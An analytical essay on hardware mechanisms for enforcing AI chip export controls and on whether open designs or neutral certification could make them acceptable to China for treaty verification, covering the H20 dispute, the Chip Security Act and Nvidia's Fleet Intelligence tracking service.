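# Can technical transparency overcome the political origin of export-control chip mechanisms?

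## Chip mechanisms built for export control, and the two arguments about them

AI chips are processors that carry out the parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American firm Nvidia leads the market for them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China. An *export-control chip mechanism* is a function in or around a chip that helps a government enforce limits on who may have or use it, such as a check on the chip's location or a licence the chip needs to keep running.

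The early American proposals for such mechanisms aimed first at *denial*, which means keeping a technology from a rival. Some of the same researchers, and others since, have suggested that similar mechanisms could serve *verification*, which means checking, with evidence each party can trust, that the parties to an agreement are complying. For example, if the United States and China agreed to limit the size of the AI systems either may train, chips could help show that both were keeping to the limit. People disagree about whether China would accept, for that purpose, a device that the United States first wanted in order to keep chips away from it. One argument is that published designs and neutral inspectors could make the device acceptable. The other is that its *political origin* (who first built it, against whom and for what purpose) keeps it suspect however open it becomes.

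### Why the United States controls AI chips

The usual reason for targeting hardware is that a government can withhold a chip, which is a physical object, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that a handful of companies, mostly in countries allied with the United States, dominate the supply chain. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule on them leaves nearly all of the electronics trade unaffected. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions how much leverage hardware gives, citing the Chinese firm DeepSeek, which built competitive models by using its hardware more efficiently.

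The US government has repeatedly changed its rules on chip exports. The first set dates from 7 October 2022, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls. BIS tightened them a year later, partly to stop Nvidia from selling chips designed to fall just under the thresholds, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the extension. In January 2026 BIS loosened its policy on certain chips bound for China, replacing a "presumption of denial", under which it refused licences by default, with case-by-case review (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*,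 2026). The administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional committee figures reported by Reuters. In November 2026 BIS tightened the rules again by requiring a licence for advanced chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

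Enforcement is the weak point of export controls, because once a chip has left the exporter, the US government cannot reliably tell who has it. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 AI chips through a shell company he had set up in Malaysia. He installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. Inspections may not be enough to catch such smuggling. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports a 2026 indictment in which American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of filling a facility with dummy servers to stand in for machines already sent to China. The dummies allegedly carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers.

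### What the mechanisms do

A report from the chip itself would be harder to fake than a sticker. The simplest proposal is *location verification*, which estimates where a chip is, usually from how long it takes to respond to a signal from a server at a known position. The estimate is too coarse to give an address, but it can establish that a chip is not in China. Members of the US Congress backing the Chip Security Act, a bill under consideration in 2026, want to require companies to verify that their chips stay in authorised places.

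Location verification needs some assurance that the right chip answered, which *attestation* provides. An attestation is a signed statement from a device about its identity, firmware (the low-level software that runs it) or state, which the recipient checks against a known key. Nvidia's H100 chip already has the components for this. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), Nvidia fuses secret keys into the chip at the factory, and the chip checks at startup that its firmware carries a valid signature. It can then issue a signed report on its condition, which a protected area of a separate processor checks. Nvidia built this for cloud customers who share machines with strangers, and the protections do not stop someone who can physically tamper with the chip.

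A *renewable operating licence* goes further and lets someone act on what the reports show. The chip needs a valid licence key to run. In one version, the licence covers a set amount of computation, a counter runs down as the chip computes, and at zero the chip slows or stops. Ansari cites a design from the research institute RAND in which an expired licence cuts the chip to 1% of its performance. Another design, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks for current authorisation independently, so an attacker cannot defeat the scheme at a single point. All of these designs amount to a slow *kill switch*, a function that lets someone else disable a device remotely, because the licence issuer can slow or stop a chip by not renewing its licence, without sending a command.

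The mechanisms differ in readiness. Ansari rates software-based location checks as near-term and hardware off-switches as still in need of research.

### The CNAS proposal of 2024 and its second purpose

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024) is an early statement of the denial purpose. Its main proposal is a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from operating unless its firmware was up to date and, if a licence was required, the licence was current. The manufacturer or a regulator would supply the licence key. As a first step, exporters could use a firmware update to load an early version onto chips already bound for places with a high risk of smuggling. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security.

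CNAS called export-control enforcement the "especially promising near-term application" and listed enforcing the terms of international agreements among later ones. It also recommended installing the features before anyone had settled on a use for them, because they "need not be used immediately" and would allow quick responses to new threats. The proposal did not require secret monitoring or *backdoors*, meaning hidden access to a device that its user has not agreed to. CNAS said it wanted to make controls more precise so that Washington could relax them for lower-risk buyers, including some in China.

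Using the mechanisms for verification instead of denial takes little engineering, because the main changes are in who requests the information and who acts on it.

| Mechanism | In the service of denial | In the service of verification |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Washington learns that an exported chip may have reached China | Each party shows the other that its declared chips are at the declared sites |
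| Attestation | An exporter confirms that a chip still runs the firmware it shipped with | Inspectors confirm that a chip runs firmware both parties agreed to, or check its report of how much computing it has done |
| Operating licence | An American regulator stops renewing the licence of a smuggled chip | A joint body stops renewing licences when a party blocks inspection |

The same overlap appears in proposals for international AI agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) classifies the measures in eight of them. Seven include a registry of chip locations, four include on-chip verification, four include kill switches and three include offline licensing of the kind just described. Three of the eight also keep export controls on AI chips, so some treaties would still deny chips to those who stay outside. In one draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the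 Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an Executive Council could remotely disable chips whose compliance it could not verify. CNAS wanted the same function for smuggled chips, but here the Council would control it.

The word "verification" obscures this difference. Avellar and Grunewald use it to mean finding out whether someone has broken American export controls, and in their scheme this is done by BIS, the exporter or a BIS-accredited auditor. They add that the same methods could help monitor future international agreements and that export control is a good place to test them. That may be right, but a method that works when one government checks everyone else has not yet been shown to convince a government that is itself being inspected, which is harder.

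### The argument from transparency

The hopeful view rests on two tools. An *open specification* is a published design that anyone may read and test. *Neutral certification* is examination of a device or system by a body that neither rival controls. With these, the argument runs as follows:

1. A rival refuses an export-control chip mechanism chiefly because it fears functions that the maker has not disclosed.
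2. Open specifications and neutral certification can rule such functions out.
3. Once they have, whatever objection remains is weak.
4. So a sufficiently open mechanism can win acceptance for verification, even if it began as a tool of denial.

The fear of hidden functions has a historical basis. CNAS itself cites the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with built-in government access to private data, as the example of what not to build. Publishing a mechanism's design is a sensible answer to the worry about another Clipper. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) is a proposed tamper-resistant unit on AI chips that would check or enforce agreed rules. Ansari reports that its designers recommend open-source security components so that the public can audit the logic.

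An open specification does not by itself rule out hidden functions, because the installed chip may not follow it. Ansari considers the most serious threat from a state to be a backdoor inserted during design, manufacturing or packaging, which would then spread through a whole production run. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a study of how to check that factories make the chips they claim to make, finds that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. It proposes layers of countermeasures, with the strictest assurance for the most critical chips and verification by neutral third parties. It aims for hardware trust that is "measurable rather than assumed", even between geopolitical competitors. This has not yet been achieved, though nothing in principle prevents it.

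The argument depends most on its least secure premise, that any remaining objection is weak. A kill switch is still a kill switch when a public manual documents it. The CNAS design adds a second difficulty because its security module would force users to install new firmware when someone found a flaw. This is good security practice, but the firmware a certifier examined in March may no longer be running in June, and the party that writes the updates decides what changes. A defender of transparency can answer that the certifier should approve every update before it takes effect. That would work, but it would give the certifier a veto over the device, so the proposal would now require sharing control as well as disclosing the design.

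### The argument from origin

The sceptical view starts from the history of the mechanism and ends with a claim about what openness cannot do:

1. The United States developed the mechanism in order to deny chips to China.
2. It still has the motive to use it that way, and it keeps the means.
3. By accepting the mechanism, China would treat the denial as legitimate.
4. Publishing the design changes none of this.
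5. So China has good reason to refuse, however open the design.

The opening claim is more accurate about the proposals than about their components. Nvidia built the H100's attestation for cloud customers, and CNAS notes that commercial products already use hardware licences and that Apple and Google use on-chip checks. The plan to combine these components on exported AI chips and connect them to American licensing does have a political origin. A treaty that used the same components under a different plan would be less compromised by that origin than the argument suggests.

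There is plenty of evidence for the motive. The Commerce Department described its November 2026 rule as a way to stop buyers from getting round "existing restrictions on access to sensitive American technology", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. O'Gara and colleagues, who hope that hardware mechanisms will support international cooperation, also expect reliable location reports to make it possible to deactivate chips that turn up in export-controlled countries. American policy changes often. Washington sometimes relaxes its controls, as it did for Nvidia's H200 chip in 2026, but a promise not to use an installed mechanism may last only as long as the administration that made it. Chatham House, writing with America's partners in mind, calls recent policy "inconsistent and mercurial".

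Ansari writes that the main objection to disabling chips remotely is "political, not technical," because the power to do so concentrates leverage in a way that many states will find unacceptable. On this account, better engineering alone will not remove the objection. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for an AI inspectorate, operates with the consent of its member states and cannot shut down a reactor remotely.

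Whether the claim about legitimacy holds depends on the terms, and some proposals fit it closely. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would reward firms that add security features with easier access to allied and neutral markets, but not to China or Russia. O'Gara and colleagues want access to large-scale computing to follow rules "agreed by democratic nations". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which sees adoption rather than feasibility as the main obstacle, presents safety conditions on chips as an extension of the existing export-control regime, with a firmer institutional basis. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from these proposals that accepting the chip means accepting the regime. But a treaty need not be written that way. American chips could carry the same module under the same rules, and China could put on record that it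 rejects the export controls while accepting the inspections.

### Function, control and purpose

The two arguments often miss each other because "we don't trust this chip" can express three different objections, each with its own remedy.

The objection may concern what the device does, such as whether it has a radio, accepts an undocumented command or leaks information. Engineers can answer such questions by examining the design and the device, so transparency is the right tool.

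Or it may concern *control after installation*, the power to change, read or switch off a mechanism once it is in use, through keys, updates, law or supply. This concern can remain even if the design is fully public. One mechanism in the CNAS working paper limits how many chips can exchange data at high speed, and the exporter can update the settings after the sale. A buyer could read the full specification and still not know next year's limit. The concern extends beyond China. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, warns that policies like the Chip Security Act could erode global trust in American technology if Washington does not calibrate them carefully.

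Researchers have suggested splitting the keys, so that a licence needs approval from several governments. If every government must approve a renewal, any one of them can shut down everyone's chips by withholding its signature. If a majority is enough, a bloc of allies can shut down an outsider's chips. If all must agree before a chip is disabled, each government can veto action against itself, and the mechanism can't be enforced against the states that most need constraining. With only two governments, a majority is the same as unanimity, so either each can shut down the other's chips or each can veto the disabling of its own. Ansari notes that no one has produced a detailed design for sharing authority in this way.

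The last objection is to the purpose of the rule the chip enforces, and only changing the rule would answer it. A rival might know exactly what the chip does and hold half the keys, and still say the rule is unjust because it gives one country fewer chips than another.

### When origin is evidence

Judging a claim or a thing by its origin when the origin has no bearing on the point at issue is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. "Washington wanted this circuit, so it must contain a backdoor" is an example of this fallacy once a competent examiner has taken the circuit apart and found no backdoor. But a tool's origin is relevant to predicting how people will use it, because the purpose they wanted it for is evidence of how they may want to use it later.

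A little probability shows where the boundary lies. Let D stand for a later return to denial, O for the mechanism's origin, M for the builder's present motive and C for its present means, hidden ones included. If China knew M and C completely, the origin would tell it nothing more:

P(D | O, M, C) = P(D | M, C)

But China cannot observe M, so it has to infer Washington's intentions from conduct, including Washington's reason for wanting the mechanism. C is easier to see, because someone can find out who holds the keys and who signs the updates. The history matters a great deal if Washington alone holds the keys, but if the means are truly absent, D is close to impossible and the history no longer matters for prediction. Transparency lowers the chance that C includes something undeclared, but it does not change the declared means.

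The legitimacy complaint is about what acceptance would signify. It makes no prediction, so this analysis does not apply to it. A state can make the complaint even when it is quite sure that nobody will ever switch its chips off.

### Distrust as a pretext

Both arguments assume that the rival's stated distrust is sincere, which may be naive. A government that wants to build up its own chip makers has an obvious reason to make security complaints about foreign competitors. *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that Beijing is said to be hesitant about buying the H200 while China's own chip industry accelerates. If the distrust is a pretext, refusals should rise and fall with the supply of domestic substitutes, regardless of the terms of control. Better terms should sometimes work if the distrust is sincere.

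A state that sincerely feared foreign control would also build its own chips, so a preference for domestic suppliers is weak evidence of bad faith. Chatham House recommends something similar to America's own partners, which it thinks should be careful about relying on AI infrastructure they do not control. The evidence is stronger when the rival rejects an offer that would have fully met its stated complaint, but such offers are rare.

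### Five facts to establish in each case

Past disputes over security technology can partly test the two arguments if the same five facts are recorded for each dispute. The first is what the builder opened to inspection, which could be a specification, source code, the data, or only a room in which to look at them. The second is who certified the result, since a builder's own certificate does little to reassure a rival. The third is who controlled the mechanism after installation, which on the reasoning above should determine how much its origin matters. The fourth is what the accepting side gained, because a state may accept a device it distrusts to get something it badly wants, and its acceptance would then be weak evidence of trust. The fifth is whether it accepted. The origin argument would be weaker if openness alone regularly led rivals to accept systems that the builder still controlled,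 and the transparency argument would be weaker if rivals kept refusing well-certified systems until control changed hands.

The 2024 CNAS proposal can serve as a test case. It offered openness through standards and reference designs from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and through a public prize for finding flaws in existing chips. American agencies would have done the testing, and the manufacturer or a regulator would have held the licence keys after installation. China stood to gain if Washington relaxed its presumption of denial for lower-risk Chinese customers, as BIS did for certain chips two years later. CNAS addressed its recommendations to American policymakers and named allied governments for them to consult, and its plan did not depend on China's consent.

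## China's security complaint against Nvidia's H20 chip

In the summer of 2025, China's government publicly objected to mechanisms of the kind CNAS had proposed. The dispute was over the H20, a processor Nvidia developed for Chinese customers after Washington tightened its export rules in 2023. DW's Chinese-language report *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* says Washington barred H20 sales to China in April 2025 and lifted the ban in July. By the end of that month, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to answer for alleged backdoors in the chip. Much of the regulator's case concerned proposals then under discussion in Washington, including a bill before Congress.

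### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced a House version a week later, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill.

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) has two stages. In the first, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require location verification on every controlled AI chip before export, within 180 days of enactment. Licensed exporters would have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. The Secretary could also keep a register of each exported chip's location and current user.

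The second stage is vaguer, and a foreign buyer has more to fear from it. The Commerce and Defense Departments would study what further mechanisms to add, and Commerce would then have two years to require the ones it judged appropriate. The study would include "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The added mechanisms could serve any national security or foreign policy objective the Secretary considered appropriate. *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, a critical American analysis from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, took modifying a chip's functionality to mean degrading its performance or installing a kill switch. The Senate text does not rule out that reading.

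A draft substitute dated 15 July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), is milder. It gives Commerce a year instead of 180 days, and it lets companies prove location by on-site audits or by certificates from an American-headquartered firm as well as by signal. The draft is a marked-up text, and the markings appear to strike out the study of ways to alter smuggled chips. It also has a clause that the Senate bill lacks. Under this clause, no one may construe the Act as directing the Secretary to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a device stop working outside a permitted area.)

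Supporters have overstated what this clause does. The CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for the bill, claims in *The Chip Security Act* that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause limits only what the Act itself orders the Secretary to do, not what the Secretary may require under other laws. A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes Commerce's authority to block or allow advanced chip exports as broad. The Fund also says that location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem to report, but the July draft still lets the Secretary build a register of chip locations and demand the information for it.

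### The summons of 31 July 2025

*China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (Geopolitechs, 2025) translates the short statement that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published when it summoned Nvidia. The CAC asserted that Nvidia's chips had "been exposed for having serious security issues", without saying who had exposed them or what the issues were. It noted that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry "tracking and location" features. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were "already mature". Citing three Chinese laws on network security, data security and personal information, it required Nvidia to explain the risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20 and to submit supporting materials.

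The CAC cited no technical evidence about the H20. It did not mention a test, a suspicious component, a firmware version or unexplained network traffic. Its reference to lawmakers is evidence of American intentions, but at that point their bill had not become law and did not require Nvidia to do anything. It also cited unnamed experts on what Nvidia would be able to build.

The CAC called both location checks and remote shutdown mature, but the experts' claim is right only about location checks. Researchers have demonstrated these on Nvidia's H100 chip, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documentation shows that the processors already contain the cryptographic key needed for such checks. But Ansari rated hardware off-switches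 as still at the research stage in 2026.

The two also work quite differently. A location check only times the chip's signed reply to a server. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of *t* seconds puts a ceiling on the chip's distance *d* from the server:

*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply within 4 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away, so a server in Malaysia that gets such a reply has ruled out China. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion also causes delay. The exchange gives the server no way to read the chip's data or stop its work, and Transformer concluded that the method needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch.

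A location check would reveal little about an H20, because it is meant to find chips that have reached China without permission, and Washington had just permitted H20 sales there. A Chinese company running licensed H20s would have more reason to fear remote shutdown or a register showing which company was using each chip.

The specialists who spoke to Transformer were discussing what Nvidia could add to its chips with new firmware, and some of them favour adding it. Their comments give some support to the CAC's worry about the future, but not to the claim that the H20 already had a backdoor. To show that the chip has this function, and not only that American politicians want it, the CAC would have needed an examination of the chip, and it did not cite one.

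The CAC had not reached a verdict when it summoned Nvidia. Geopolitechs points out that a summons is not normally a penalty in Chinese law. A regulator may reasonably ask questions before it has proof. A formal cybersecurity review would have been more serious. The CAC opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and failed the company on 21 May, after which some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products. Geopolitechs thought a review of Nvidia would become more likely if Washington kept pushing location verification. A week before the summons, the White House had published an AI Action Plan that told officials to explore using location features to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern".

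### Nvidia's denial

An Nvidia spokesperson replied the same evening that the company's chips had no backdoors and gave no one a way to access or control them remotely. In early August the company published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr.

Reber addressed Washington as much as Beijing. He argued that a kill switch is a vulnerability no matter who controls it, because hackers and hostile governments will look for it, and he cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, but he accepted optional software that the user controls and monitoring tools that run with the user's knowledge and consent.

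As an answer to the CAC, the post is only an assurance, with no specification, source code or examiner's report on the H20. Reber recommended "independent validation" as the proper way to secure a product but did not name anyone who had validated the H20. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to deny the charge. Reuters had reported that week that the company had ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets from its manufacturer, TSMC.

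A buyer who believed the denial could still worry about what Nvidia might do later. Nvidia signs the firmware for chips of this generation, which gives it much control over what they run after the sale, and it has to obey American law. Reber could vouch for the H20 as it was in August 2025, but his promise that Nvidia chips would never contain a kill switch was less reliable, because Congress might one day require one.

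### The sovereignty objection

*The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift*, a March 2026 commentary by Yao Xu and Li Chenyao of Fudan University in Shanghai, made a broader complaint that does not depend on hidden functions. It discussed a draft American rule, which the government had just withdrawn, that would have made chip exports to any country depend on how much computing power the buyer wanted. They considered what would happen if Washington granted exemptions for small purchases only to buyers whose chips had the location checks in the Chip Security Act. Even a research institution in Europe or Asia, they argued, would then fall within the "traceable reach" of American regulators. If its chips turned up in the wrong place, it could lose the exemption, and companies that serviced the chips could also face American penalties.

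Yao and Li used stronger language about in-person inspections. Under the draft rule, they wrote, American officials might claim authority to enter data centres abroad, examine the servers and read the operating logs. They called this a direct challenge to the host country's "judicial sovereignty" and said Washington would be treating infrastructure on other countries' soil as an American "enclave". Most of their examples are third countries, including Britain and the Gulf states, so they were defending national sovereignty in general more than China's in particular.

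Yao and Li also described the disclosures that the draft rule would have demanded of larger buyers as "largely one-way transparency". They were objecting to what Washington would learn about buyers. Publishing a mechanism's design would show buyers how it works, but even a better specification would not address that objection. Requiring American data centres to pass the same checks might. An arms-control treaty could include such a requirement, but the Chip Security Act covers only chips that leave the United States or move between or within foreign countries.

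China's Foreign Ministry has made a similar objection. At a press briefing on 17 November 2026, its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called American export controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", the second term meaning the use of American law to govern conduct abroad. In the remarks quoted by the state-run Global Times, he objected to the controls themselves, a complaint that no change to a chip would satisfy, and did not mention backdoors.

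### The Act's progress to December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute version of the Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* on the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The Justice Department had charged three people that month with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, which gave supporters a new example to cite. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip makers, also opposed the bill in March, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

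Other opponents warn that buyers will go elsewhere. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalled voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of those rules. He expects chip tracking to have a similar effect. If so, the distrust Beijing voiced in 2025 could spread to customers who have no dispute with Washington. Supporters answer that tracking would let Washington allow freer sales to trusted countries, because it would no longer have to restrict a whole region to stop smugglers.

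By November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The bill had gained momentum after The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed an executive close to Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset, which Beijing denied. The White House had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. Around the start of December Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology. On 3 December, with Congress still considering the Act, the head of an AI safety campaign group put the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing as high as 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation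 to rein in chip sales* (2026).

The Act would locate smuggled chips but could not disable them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 under which advanced processors would need an operating licence, and each chip would have to verify its licence before going online. He therefore treats location tracking as a first step towards something closer to what the CAC said it feared. The clause about kill switches would not protect Chinese buyers from a later law.

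### Did Beijing simply want buyers to choose Chinese chips?

The security complaint also suited China's chip industry. On 21 July 2025, ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign-made chips might contain deliberate backdoors and suggested that people in key confidential positions use domestic chips and operating systems. Over the following weeks, Chinese authorities sent notices to a range of firms discouraging them from using the H20, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

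The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had publicly described the H20 as a "fourth-generation" chip that was not advanced, and said that selling it could help curb the growth of Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. These remarks gave a government that wanted Huawei to grow a motive to discourage use of the H20, even if it was certain that the chip was secure. Geopolitechs reports that scepticism about the H20 rose sharply in China after the remarks. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that the country had asked Washington to lift the ban.

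The timing of China's complaint is consistent with both protectionism and a sincere worry about American control. Beijing summoned Nvidia in July, just after the H20 became available again, which looks like protection for Chinese suppliers. But since the ban in April, Cotton had introduced his bill and the White House had endorsed work on location verification, and both would have increased a sincere worry about American control.

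The wording of the notices is more informative. Bloomberg's sources said the guidance was strongest against using the H20 for government or national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. Concern about foreign access would explain that emphasis, since a government thinking only of Huawei's sales would have little reason to single out those uses. But the notices also discouraged purchases more generally, which security concerns explain less well.

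The H200, a much better chip, offers a second test of whether Beijing turned down the H20 mainly because it was mediocre. If so, Beijing should have been more willing to accept the H200. Yet it was reportedly hesitant about buying even after BIS relaxed its H200 policy in January 2026, and Nvidia said that August that its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was near zero. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping its licensed products of that generation to China. The Global Times account gives no reason for the halt, so the whole shortfall should not be attributed to Beijing. American conditions on the sales may also have discouraged buyers.

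Domestic supply grew over the same period. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall. One would expect reluctance to persist as substitutes multiplied if security were a pretext, but also if the objection were sincere, because the terms of control had not improved. Nvidia was still an American company, and the Chip Security Act was still pending.

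Industrial policy probably explains much of why Beijing discouraged Nvidia's chips so broadly, and the American bill explains why the complaint focused on tracking and shutdown. An offer that met the stated complaint would better show how much of Beijing's resistance came from security concerns and how much from industrial policy. Such an offer might let a Chinese laboratory take apart an H20 with the full design in hand and require a Chinese examiner to approve each firmware update before it took effect. In the summer of 2025, Nvidia was offering a modest chip, which Beijing said it had not asked for, and had answered the complaint with a blog post.

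## Nvidia's open-source tracking software and its use for export control

In August 2025 Nvidia's security chief said he could accept monitoring tools that run with the user's knowledge and consent. Four months later the company announced such a tool, which it described as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. Nvidia promised to publish the source code of the part that runs on customers' machines, and said this program could read data but not change settings. It also repeated that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

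On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that some cloud providers outside the United States must use the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, so that the Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where. Nvidia did not need to rewrite the published code to impose this requirement.

### How the service works

A technical post that Nvidia published in May 2026, when the service became generally available, describes most of the process:

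1. The customer installs a small program, called the agent, on each server that contains GPUs.
2. The agent reads the state of the machine, including power use, temperature, how busy each chip is, memory errors, the links between chips, and the versions of drivers and firmware.
3. It streams these readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The service compares them with the machine's history, flags faults and suggests repairs. The customer sees the whole fleet on a dashboard, grouped into "compute zones", which are sets of machines enrolled at the same site.
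4. For attestation, the agent asks each GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration. The GPU signs them with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia's root of trust, the key on which every other certificate in the system depends.
5. The agent sends the signed measurements to a separate Nvidia service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware. The result is a pass or a fail, and the check runs daily or on request.

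The last two steps work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of data-centre chip, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service monitors older Hopper chips but does not attest to them. The H20 and H200, which the US government has let Nvidia sell to Chinese customers, are both Hopper chips.

Attestation shows that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, but not where the chip is. It is less clear how Fleet Intelligence establishes location. An Nvidia official said in December 2025 that the software would estimate it from communication delays with servers run by Nvidia, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The technical post of May 2026 mentions compute zones but does not describe measuring delays. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that the company has not explained how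 it will check location during the audits either. If an auditor has to rely on the site the customer gave at enrolment, a dishonest customer can give a false one much more easily than it could fake communication delays.

### What the delay of a signal proves

Software can check a chip's location by timing its replies to servers called landmarks. This is far less precise than satellite positioning but harder to deceive. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the cost of faking a GPS signal at about $200. GPS signals also pass poorly through the walls of a data centre.

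The limit on a chip's distance *d* is tighter if the signal travels through optical fibre, where it covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. For a reply that arrives after 1 millisecond,

*d* ≤ 200 km/ms × 1 ms / 2 = 100 km

The maximum distance depends on the signal speed the verifier assumes. At the full speed of light, the same reply time allows a distance of up to 150 km. A cautious verifier would use that figure, because someone cheating might send the signal part of the way by radio, which is faster than fibre.

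If a verifier assumes that messages travel more slowly, it can place the chip within a smaller circle, but it is more likely to be wrong. Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so a verifier might find that messages usually cover only 100 km per millisecond and conclude from a one-millisecond round trip that the chip is within 50 km. But IAPS warns that an adversary could use "dark fibre", spare cable without the usual congestion, to answer faster than the verifier expects. On a direct private cable, the same chip could be 100 km away.

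One server can only place a chip somewhere within a circle around itself. Several servers narrow the estimate to the area where their circles overlap. Research cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) suggests that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide, and the operator could rent them from cloud companies.

A chip's owner can slow its reply to a server but cannot speed it up. A chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, needs about 20 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server through fibre. Delaying the reply only widens the circle in which the chip could be, and AI Frontiers notes that a circle covering most of the globe would itself look suspicious.

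To make a chip appear closer to the server than it is, a smuggler would need another machine near the server to answer as the chip. That machine would need the chip's secret key, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to the chip may be able to extract it.

### What CSET found

In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published *Tracking AI Chips*, which assesses whether each tracking method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It covers in-person inspections, inspections by video or mail, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. Only in-person inspections and signal timing met all four criteria.

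Timing was also cheaper than visits. *Should We Track AI Chips?*, by CSET and Tavenner, describes more than 10 million simulated scenarios used to estimate each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would catch. Visits never caught more chips per dollar than timing. CSET still calls the cost of timing "feasible but non-trivial", which is less encouraging than IAPS's estimate of under $1 million to set up a system and run it for several years. CSET recommends using visits to follow up the leads that timing produces.

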